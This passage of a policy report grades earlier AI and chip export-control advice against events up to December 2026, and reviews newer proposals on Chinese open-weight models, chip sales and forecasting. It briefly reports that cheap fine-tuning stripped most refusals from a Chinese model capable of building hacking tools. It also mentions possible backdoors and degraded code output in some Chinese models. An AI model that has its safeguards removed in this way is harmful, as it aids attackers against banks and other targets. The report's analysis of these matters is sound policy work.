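| Advice not adopted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Advice reversed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 | 0 → 1 |

Fourteen individual grades changed between the two dates.

| Case | Claim or advice | End of 2024 | December 2026 |
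|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | China cannot replace the foreign machines it needs | Held | Partly held |
| Equipment | Controls at 16 nm stop China from adding advanced capacity | Untested | Contradicted |
| Chips | Chip controls lead China to replace imports and erode the foreign lead | Untested | Partly borne out |
| Software | AI software is too hard to define for a control | Held | Partly held |
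| Misuse | AI lets more people carry out existing attacks, and faster | Partly borne out | Borne out |
| Misuse | AI makes new kinds of attack possible | Partly borne out | Borne out |
| Misuse | AI makes attacks harder to trace | Untested | Partly borne out |
| Misuse | Import best practices from fields such as computer security | Partly adopted | Adopted |
| Openness | The weaknesses AI exploits are harder to fix than software flaws | Held | Partly held |
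| China | Chinese firms follow and do not set the pace | Held | Partly held |
| China | The United States keeps a narrow lead until 2025 | Untested | Borne out |
| China | China then passes it quickly | Untested | Contradicted |
| China | Make it easier for AI researchers to immigrate | Partly adopted | Reversed |
| Compute | Set up a national research resource | Partly adopted | Adopted |

Seven premises held in full at the end of 2024, but only three did in December 2026. The predictions look better, since 16 of the 19 tested so far came true at least in part, but some of those were almost certain to. For example, China was already raising its spending on chips when Flynn predicted that it would.

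Whether the government adopted a recommendation had little to do with how well it was reasoned. The government followed both recommendations on software, although one of the premises behind them proved wrong. Ding's account of China held up much better, yet Congress ignored one of his proposals and officials followed his method only loosely.

*Seven years of AI research* (Crick, 2026) describes rereading papers Crick helped write in 2019 and finding them clear-sighted in one paragraph and outdated in the next. The question is whether anything distinguishes the two kinds of paragraph.

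### Hardware and what AI could do

Whether a premise held up may depend on its subject. Two of the three premises that still hold are about hardware: firms in three countries dominate chipmaking equipment, and computing power is China's weak point. Two of the four failed premises, that each system does one narrow job and that more data decides the race, described AI as it stood around 2018 to 2020.

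Lithography supports this pattern because the machines take so long to learn to build. In August 2026 China was making about five immersion machines a year against ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). A good machine is also not enough to win customers. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous lithography engineer with 30 years' experience, argues that Nikon's immersion machines are as good as ASML's, but that even Nikon cannot get them into advanced factories. ASML also improves its machines using data they generate as they run, which the factories can't see.

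Khan and Flynn expected the machines in China to wear out once foreign firms stopped repairing them. The same engineer, @lithos_graphein, disputes this part of their mechanism and expects Chinese engineers to take over the roughly 350 immersion machines there, dismantle them and read the data. Nobody knows who is right, because ASML still services many of the machines.

Other hardware claims did badly. Flynn's story about the TaihuLight supercomputer was false when he wrote it. CSET's forecasting scenarios treated the Chinese market as nearly irreplaceable for American chip firms, but demand from the AI boom replaced it. Khan's forecast that controls at 16 nanometres would stop China from adding advanced capacity also failed, because SMIC got more out of its older machines than he expected. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*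 that Chinese factories have approached the 5-nanometre class this way, although experts doubt that further steps would be economical.

Hardware claims were reliable about who could build a machine, but much less reliable about what a factory could do with a machine it already had. The third surviving premise, that AI software spreads easily, remains true because copying a file takes almost no effort, whatever the file can do. Better AI did little to change any of the three premises between 2020 and 2026, which would explain why they held up better than claims about narrow AI and data.

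### Kinds of harm and their dates

Two forecasts of AI misuse were more accurate about the type of harm than about its timing. Brundage and colleagues described AI-run hacking correctly in 2018, but most of the evidence appeared after their five-year horizon. The misuses that OpenAI feared from GPT-2 came with much better models.

Early warnings can make later ones less credible. Leicht (2024) argues in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that some decision-makers came away from safety advocates with an exaggerated sense of how soon AI would help people make pathogens, and that the advocates lost credibility when later evidence suggested the present risk was limited.

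On China, Allison and Schmidt were right that the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years and wrong about what would follow. Khan's forecast that China would not have a commercial EUV machine for at least a decade from 2021 has also held so far. The record on openness is mixed, because OpenAI did not list the mass production of junk web pages, which Clark considers the most disruptive use.

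The scoring rules also favour this pattern, because events can confirm an undated forecast of a kind of harm in any year but can never contradict it. The misuse case gained two full grades partly because one co-author had allowed up to ten years. Under the paper's own five-year limit, most of the evidence for those grades would not count.

### Assumptions about motives

Four of the 17 premises are mainly about what companies, governments or people want: companies want general-purpose AI software to spread, the Chinese state will hardly regulate AI, Chinese firms will follow others, and Chinese researchers will move to the United States and stay. None fully holds in December 2026, and the one about regulation failed outright.

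Washington's motives changed too. Khan and Flynn assumed that governments would use export controls for security. But in May 2025 the United States restricted exports of chip-design software in retaliation for Chinese limits on rare earths, then lifted the restriction in July once Beijing agreed to resume some sales, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025).

Bostrom's paper on openness is the best counter-example. He asked what a laboratory gains from publishing and what would make it stop, so his account still fits companies that changed course. Toner similarly said that a worse immigration climate could end America's advantage in attracting researchers. Both treated motives as products of conditions that could change, which made their claims easier to update.

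Beijing's motive, by contrast, barely changed. Khan and Flynn themselves reported that the Communist Party wanted to move toward independence in chips by 2030. Pottinger (2023), a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, quotes a 2020 address in which Xi Jinping called for tightening "international production chains' dependence on China". Khan and Flynn's plan still relied on Chinese businesses buying foreign chips, but in 2025 Chinese regulators told companies to avoid Nvidia's H20. Khan and Flynn underestimated a stated aim, and a reader could have noticed that mistake in 2020.

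### Advice for one future or for many

After GPT-2, Clark concluded that policy advocates should prefer measures that would be good in any future. Chatham House, the London policy institute, makes the related proposal that officials label each assumption behind a policy and ask what harm the policy would do if the assumption were false.

Some of the record supports Clark. Governments now monitor what AI can do, as OpenAI advised in 2019, and this is useful whether models improve quickly or slowly. The national research resource outlasted the administration that launched its pilot. Leicht argues that advocates should have spent the period after ChatGPT building expert institutions, which attract less opposition than binding rules. He notes that Britain's new Labour government mostly kept its predecessor's commitments on AI safety.

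But governments also close institutions. The Trump administration shut the State Department's office for emerging technology and the National Security Council's technology directorate, which had played a key role in the chip controls. And advice that suits every future can be nearly empty, like the 2018 recommendation that policymakers work closely with researchers.

Khan and Flynn recommended a specific measure, controls on chipmaking equipment, but its value didn't depend on one picture of AI or on a single future in which chips remain scarce and China can't make the machines. They argued that advanced chips also matter for drones, surveillance, 5G networks and supercomputers, and called it a safe bet that chips would be central to future weapons.

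Advice can also allow for several futures by saying when a policy should end. ITIF (2020), a Washington think tank on technology policy, proposed that governments remove an export control once its exclusivity condition no longer held. It also advised the United States against acting alone, but that advice looks weaker now. The United States imposed its October 2022 rules without its allies, and by the end of January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to follow, though with looser rules than the Americans wanted.

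### Ways round a rule, and changes of government

Neglect of evasion is clearest in the chip case, where Khan and Flynn said little about how buyers might cheat. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a company called "Luxuriate Your Life" that reportedly bought $390 million of servers containing banned Nvidia chips in 2024. The servers went to Malaysia, and Singapore charged three men over the purchase.

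Renting chips abroad was also an old gap. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that cloud companies had worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that selling computing power was not an export, which means they had done so for well over a decade when the 2020 briefs came out.

There was also a precedent in CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that CoCom's list of controls grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway.

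Flynn looked harder for ways around the measures he opposed than for ways around those he favoured. He listed several reasons why software controls would leak, but gave no similar list for the end-user chip controls he relied on. Other papers were more balanced. Khan and Flynn pointed out the immersion-machine loophole in the equipment controls they favoured, and Brundage and colleagues foresaw that customers might reconstruct a model they could only rent.

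Political reversal accounts for only one of the 32 grades. This understates its effect, because some of the largest reversals affected measures that none of the seven sets of recommendations had proposed, such as the AI Diffusion Rule and Biden's reporting order. The Trump administration also suspended one of its own rules, on the subsidiaries of blacklisted firms, for a year in November 2025 as part of a deal with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025).

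Equipment controls have stayed in force under three administrations. In August 2025 the second Trump administration announced that Samsung, SK Hynix and Intel would need individual licences to ship equipment to their own Chinese subsidiaries. But The Wire China reports that BIS had by then lost at least 30 percent of the staff who worked on export control policy and licences, which may have reduced its ability to apply the controls.

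### Right conclusions from wrong premises

A conclusion sometimes turns out to be right even though one of its premises was wrong. One way to tell whether this was luck is to remove that premise and see whether the remaining argument still supports the conclusion.

Flynn's advice against controls on software libraries held up. He was wrong that each trained system serves one narrow purpose, but the controls would still have been useless because copies of the libraries were everywhere. Ding's finding of a gap between China and the United States held up more easily, since taking phone users out of his index widens the gap.

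Flynn's warning about chip controls held up less well. TaihuLight is the only example in his brief, and without it the brief has only plausible reasoning. That reasoning was sound, since China later started to replace banned chips through Huawei, but a sceptical reader who checked the example in 2020 would have had good grounds to doubt the warning.

By luck, Flynn's equipment advice proved more valuable than he had argued. He was wrong about AI, and if it had remained the collection of narrow tools he described, denying China the best chips would have slowed many separate applications a little. General-purpose models take enormous amounts of computing power to train, so they made those chips far more important.

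Khan and Flynn had mainly wanted to keep China dependent, but Biden's officials adopted the advice for a reason closer to what happened. Chivvis (2026), a history of the administration's China policy that draws on interviews with officials, traces their strategy partly to a belief that AI and a few other technologies would give disproportionate gains to whoever had them first.

### How the authors shaped the policy

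Some of the people who made these recommendations later carried them out. *CSET Publishes AI Policy Recommendations for the Next Administration* (Hannas, Flagg and colleagues, 2020) offered the next president advice from eleven CSET staff, including Khan, Flynn and Tarun Chhabra. By 2021 Khan and Chhabra had joined the Biden administration, along with Matheny and Ben Buchanan from CSET and Chris McGuire, who had led research at the NSCAI.

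The Wire China, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that the group had instructions to start work on equipment controls as early as the presidential transition. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy. Gregory Allen of CSIS called CSET and the NSCAI the two most influential institutions outside government on the question.

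The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports from government records that Matheny hired Buchanan under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, one of Open Philanthropy's main funders, was also an early investor in Anthropic. Senator Ted Cruz complained that such arrangements let donors shape policy from inside. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the President and senior White House staff. The records show how CSET's people entered government, but not that donors chose the policy.

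These careers make adoption weaker evidence that the arguments persuaded outsiders, and they also affected which predictions could be tested. Khan co-wrote a 2020 prediction that commercial chip sales would preserve China's dependence, then helped design the rules that stopped sales of the best chips, which is partly why the prediction remains untested. In 2025, Khan called unlimited sales of a weakened version of Nvidia's next chip "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

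The influence of the two CSET papers had limits. The Dutch had withheld an EUV machine before either paper appeared, and the first Trump administration had already used the legal power that the October 2022 rules extended. According to The Wire China, officials planned the equipment controls first and then added AI chips, which is close to the order Flynn wanted. They issued both together because Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, and because China's military exercises after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan had made the controls seem more urgent to officials.

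The Cairo Review goes further and calls the idea of an AI arms race between the two countries a self-fulfilling prophecy. But Beijing set targets for replacing foreign equipment before this circle advised controlling it.

### How far seven cases go

The 79 grades provide much less evidence than 79 independent tests would. Three of the nine predictions graded "borne out" in December 2026, one each from Matheny, Ding, and Allison and Schmidt, depend on the fact that American companies still make the strongest models. The same fact contradicts Allison and Schmidt's forecast that China would then pull ahead. If Chinese companies had taken the lead in 2025, all four grades would have changed.

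The people behind the recommendations also overlap with those behind the evidence used to score them. GovAI says that its research fed into the International AI Safety Report, which supplied evidence for the openness case. In an early assessment, *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Rasser and Wolf (2022) judged that the administration got the scope, scale and timing of the October 2022 controls right. CSET (2022) lists Kevin Wolf as one of its fellows.

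Patterns found by searching after the events may also fit by chance. Most of the six patterns tested above apply to about four cases. If each case had a 50 percent chance of fitting, a pattern would fit all four one time in 16, and the probability that at least one of six such patterns would do so is 1 − (15/16)⁶, or about 32 percent. A perfect fit would therefore not be very surprising, and every pattern here has counter-examples.

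The hardware pattern deserves somewhat more trust because Flynn proposed a version of it in February 2020, before the results were known. He ranked the possible targets of export control, called controls on chipmaking equipment "highly effective", and judged controls in the other areas likely to be ineffective or damaging. Hindsight can still influence how a scorer grades his ranking.

The equipment case also shows how much the grades depend on the scorer. A sceptic and a sympathiser could read the same evidence and grade four of the case's ten premises and predictions differently.

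| Claim | Grade given, December 2026 | Sceptic | Sympathiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| China makes about 2 percent of equipment | Partly held | Failed | Held |
| China cannot replace the foreign machines it needs | Partly held | Failed | Held |
| Without EUV, China does not get beyond 7 nm | Borne out | Contradicted | Borne out |
| Controls at 16 nm stop China from adding advanced capacity | Contradicted | Contradicted | Untested |

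The sceptic points out that China's share of equipment sales had passed 3 percent by 2023, that Chinese immersion machines have reached customers, and that SMIC's newest process has a higher transistor density than TSMC's 6-nanometre one. Khan and Flynn wrote that China would not progress beyond 7 nanometres. The stricter test of doubled density comes from Khan's later report.

The sympathiser replies that 3 percent is still tiny, that Chinese firms have delivered five machines, and that some of the hardest parts in those machines are foreign. *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) cites an estimate that Huawei's Kirin 9030 Pro performed like a flagship Android phone chip three years older. The sympathiser would also leave the capacity forecast open, since the two new processes and SMIC's licences to Hua Hong don't show how many wafers anyone makes.

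Both scorers are being reasonable. The sceptic gives the equipment case two full marks ("held" or "borne out") and four failures, counting contradicted predictions. The sympathiser gives it five full marks and no failures, and the grades above give it three full marks and one failure. Across the 47 premises and predictions in all seven cases, the December 2026 grades include 12 full marks and seven failures. Using the sceptic's scores for the equipment case alone would change those totals to 11 and ten, and using the sympathiser's would change them to 14 and six. If the two scorers disagreed at the same rate in every case, their totals would differ by about 14 full marks, which is more than the 12 in the table.

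## What the record means for advice given now

The grades are more useful as a guide to how advice tends to go wrong. They depend too much on the scorer to show how likely a new recommendation is to be right. Each question below comes from a mistake in at least one of the seven cases.

1. Which premise describes what AI can do today, and what is left of the advice without it? Flynn's claim that each system does one job was out of date within months.
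2. Who gains by going round the rule, and how would they do it? The 2020 chip briefs barely considered that Chinese firms could rent chips abroad.
3. What does the advice assume that companies or governments want, and what would change their minds?
4. Whom does the main premise serve, and has anyone else checked it? Chatham House notes that policy assumptions tend to serve particular groups. Nobody seems to have checked the TaihuLight story before CSET printed it twice.
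5. What result, by what date, would show that the advice was wrong?
6. Would the policy survive a change of government or a trade deal?

### Barring Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino (Homeland Security) and John Moolenaar (the Select Committee on China), published a report on their seven-month investigation. It compares Chinese open-weight models to Huawei's telecoms equipment (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later paid $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen think models are harder to trace than the equipment, since a company can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into another product.

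Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, counts twelve recommendations. One would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Waivers would be granted through a narrow process, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

The chairmen concede the obvious objection, that American companies use these models because no American model is as good at the price. They say the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, they want the administration to help build an alternative by giving American open-weight developers access to federal computing and directing agencies to use their products.

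Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, raised a different objection before the report came out. He told CNBC, in remarks reprinted on Slashdot, that it is "ultimately impossible to ban" China's open models. The chairmen don't propose a general ban. They want a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials" for products that contain a model.

Those records will work only if suppliers fill them in honestly. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot AI, and the public found out only when an independent developer identified the underlying model. A contractor who saves money with a cheap model has little reason to question the model's supplier closely.

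The comparison with Huawei is weaker than it looks, because software is easier to replace than radio masts. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses to different models almost immediately. Even the chairmen describe months of work, whereas replacing Huawei's equipment took years.

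The chairmen's most alarming evidence concerns people the ban would not affect, since criminals and foreign spies don't need federal contracts. In September an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete hacking tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Bot Mutiny reports that an estimated $4,400 of work cut the Zhipu model's refusals from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent. In South Korea, an attacker broke into several large banks with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. This evidence supports other items on the chairmen's list, such as sharing information about threats, much better than it supports the ban.

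There is less evidence of danger inside a contractor's own systems. Independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Senator Tom Cotton, who asked for a similar ban in July, warned of hidden backdoors and wrote that "auditing produces limited assurances", according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. He may be right, but if a clean audit proves nothing, no audit could show that he is wrong. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants the Commerce Department to publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, which would produce evidence that can be checked.

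The ban's political future is also uncertain. In 2025 the China committee had already suggested barring agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, as Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’* reported. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). But the chairmen published hours after President Trump returned from a friendly meeting with Xi Jinping, and the administration was considering a milder rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

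### Loosening the chip controls

In February 2026, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. It starts with the case for strict controls, which is that delaying China by a few years could give the United States a permanent advantage if superintelligence is close and only the best chips can produce it.

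Brookings thinks the first condition no longer looks true, because AI scaling "seems to have hit a wall". If it is false, the controls shut American firms out of the world's largest chip market and let Chinese chips replace theirs. The controls also seem to achieve little, since DeepSeek and Alibaba built strong models anyway, and Zhipu built one entirely on Chinese chips.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said of the H200 decision that "we are literally handing away our advantage". Brookings replies by citing a *Foreign Affairs* article in which Sullivan and Tal Feldman wrote that much of the choice depends on whether AI will accelerate toward superintelligence or level off. Brookings also notes that the licences limit exports to China to half of what American customers buy and require sellers to check buyers to keep the chips from the military.

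The case for selling the chips depends on a claim about the pace of AI progress in early 2026, which is the kind of claim that did worst in the older advice.

### How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

Several groups had forecast that pace before Brookings wrote. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, runs a panel that asks experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters" (people with the best records at predicting world events) the same questions about AI. The writer Benjamin Todd joined it in August 2025. His *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts, from the panel and elsewhere, with what happened.

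| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | Todd | 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 40 percent by the end of 2025, 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
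| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4 percent by the end of 2025 | 5.7 percent |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in maths | Over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were too low, but higher than most. On the programming test, the average forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public were all well below 23 percent. Overall, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months.

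Todd attributes some of the misses to a mistake about scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is equivalent to one from 10 to 20 percent, so a forecaster who expects 10 to become 12 will be far too low. Todd also did not know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there has been none. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

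All of these misses cover one period in which AI sped up, so a single error about the trend would produce most of the table. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss and graded his own. A reader who now doubles every forecast could easily overshoot, and Todd reports doing better after correcting both mistakes at the end of 2025. One good call doesn't prove general skill either. Eric Schmidt was among the few who predicted the progress in maths, but he had also predicted that China would overtake the United States.

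Even with those discounts, the results count against the claim that AI progress had stalled. The FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, two months before Brookings published, had already beaten Todd's forecast for the end of 2026. Todd also finds that four sources of progress have all kept working: initial training, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and better software around them. The first three use a lot of chips. These findings weaken the possible defense that the newer gains did not come from training ever larger models.

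Fast progress on tests doesn't show that superintelligence is near, so the "if" in Brookings' title is still open. But Brookings' main reason for doubting it no longer holds.

#### When underestimating progress matters

If AI progresses faster than forecast, the Brookings argument reverses, because it depends on a slowdown. Defences are only late. For example, a bank that expects criminals to have a powerful hacking model in a year will schedule its repairs too late if they get one in six months.

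The error strengthens some advice, as it did Flynn's call for equipment controls. It both strengthens and weakens the case for the House chairmen's ban. Better models make a hidden flaw more dangerous, but new models also replace old ones so quickly that a company is less likely to get stuck with a Chinese one.

### Twenty-three "low-regret" recommendations

In August 2026 Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* to help the United States prepare for AI systems that speed up their own improvement by doing AI research. Saif Khan apparently also co-wrote the 2020 equipment paper.

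They do not ask the government to slow AI down now, and aren't certain that doing so would ever be worth it. They looked for measures that cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never arrives. The measures also had to be aimed only at serious and irreversible harms, not delay the spread of existing AI, not penalise cautious laboratories and countries, and not create a regulator that someone could easily misuse. Their list includes:

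- at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI for the Commerce Department;
- $80 million a year for a system that detects new pathogens early;
- research on ways for rival countries to check how each other's data centres are used, a field with barely 50 people worldwide;
- controls on all sales of immersion lithography machines to China, through the MATCH Act, a bill due to pass as part of the yearly defence act;
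- tighter controls on AI chips.

Fist and colleagues respond to the natural complaint that cutting off a large export market is hardly "low-regret". They argue that chips are in short supply, so every chip sold to China is one that an American organisation can't use. This answers Brookings' worry about lost revenue for as long as the shortage lasts. It doesn't obviously apply to lithography machines, where ASML would bear most of the cost and the Dutch government would have to agree or face American rules.

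Fist and colleagues treat evasion much more carefully than the 2020 briefs did. They estimate that American firms can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but have only about 10 times as much available to use, and they name the leaks: licensed sales, smuggling, front companies that order chips from TSMC or Samsung, and renting computing power. The White House says that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model when Fist and colleagues wrote, on Nvidia's newest chips in Thailand. If so, American chips still matter a great deal to China's best developers, which weakens Brookings' claim that the controls achieve little. It would also show that the controls leaked badly. The November rule on remote access has since covered part of that gap.

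Their forecast of what tighter policy would achieve is harder to accept. They put the American lead at about eight months and say it could grow to more than two years. By their figures, stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models would add about seven months, bringing the lead to about fifteen. Tighter controls on chips and equipment would add "several" more. For the lead to pass two years, those controls and faster construction of data centres would together have to add more than nine months. The seven-month figure is also an industry estimate, and that industry includes the American companies that would gain from action against distillation.

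They estimated from the eight-month gap that Chinese organisations would have a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to strengthen defences. Zhipu's model matched Mythos Preview at building hacking tools in September, so defenders had about one month to prepare for that ability.

### What would settle each one

In the table below, only the forecast about Mythos originally had a date, so the other deadlines are this report's suggestions. They are late enough for a policy to take effect and early enough that people will still remember the argument.

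| Advice | Claim | What to look for | By | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House chairmen | Chinese models carry hidden dangers for contractors | A confirmed case of deliberate harmful behaviour in a model that a company was using | End of 2028 | Untested |
| House chairmen | Federal help can produce an American alternative | An American model among the three best open-weight ones | End of 2027 | Untested |
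| House chairmen | Bar the models from contract work and infrastructure | A law or order that covers more than DeepSeek | End of 2027 | Not adopted |
| Brookings | AI scaling has hit a wall | Scores on hard tests level off | End of 2026 | Failed |
| Brookings | Looser controls keep the Chinese market for American firms | Chinese companies buy licensed H200s in bulk when both governments allow it | End of 2027 | Untested |
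| Fist and colleagues | China has a Mythos-level model by the end of 2026 | Matching results on the same tests | End of 2026 | Partly borne out |
| Fist and colleagues | The full set of measures stretches the American lead past two years | Chinese models trail by more than 24 months on Epoch AI's combined score | End of 2029 | Untested |
| Fist and colleagues | Adopt the 23 recommendations | A count of all 23, including the ones nobody took up | End of 2027 | Partly adopted |

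If the ban in the first row works, nobody will see the harm it prevented, and the chairmen can't avoid that problem. The best evidence would come from companies the ban doesn't cover, such as Airbnb, whose customised Alibaba model handles about 80,000 customer conversations a day. If inspectors examine such systems for two years and find nothing, the case for a ban gets weaker, though Cotton's point about audits would still apply.

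The MATCH Act could also provide a test of the forecast that equipment firms would lose little revenue in the long run, because controls on every immersion machine would come close to what Khan and Flynn asked for in 2020. The controls would be more likely to last through a trade deal, since a law is harder to undo than a Commerce Department rule.

### The case against relying on the record

Authors in 2026 know much more than their predecessors. Khan and Flynn worked from an industry database and published figures, while the House chairmen obtained internal documents from three companies and received classified briefings. Fist and colleagues had regular measurements of how far Chinese models trail American ones, which didn't exist in 2020.

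Advisers today also have better help with forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions. In one contest reported by Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professionals beat the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points a question, a gap far too small to be significant. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points.

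But recommendations depend on answers to conditional questions, such as what China would do if the United States banned a chip. Alexander lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges.

A more serious objection is that AI itself has changed. General-purpose models surprised most of the earlier authors, but authors writing now already know about them and can't make the same mistake. Claims about hardware may also stop holding up better than other claims, because AI that does skilled engineering might shorten the time it takes to learn to build lithography machines. Anyone who trusts the hardware claims of 2026 because those of 2020 held up is assuming that AI won't shorten that time much.

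Seven old cases from overlapping circles are weak evidence of what a new author will get wrong. At most, they are directly relevant to Khan, who was too optimistic about controls at 16 nanometres and now forecasts large gains from closing the gaps. That earlier error is a reason to examine the two-year figure closely, but it isn't evidence for or against the early warning system for pathogens.

The questions don't depend much on the record being representative, because a reader can check the answer to each in the document itself or in the news. A sceptic could have caught the TaihuLight error in 2020 without knowing how any other AI policy advice had turned out.
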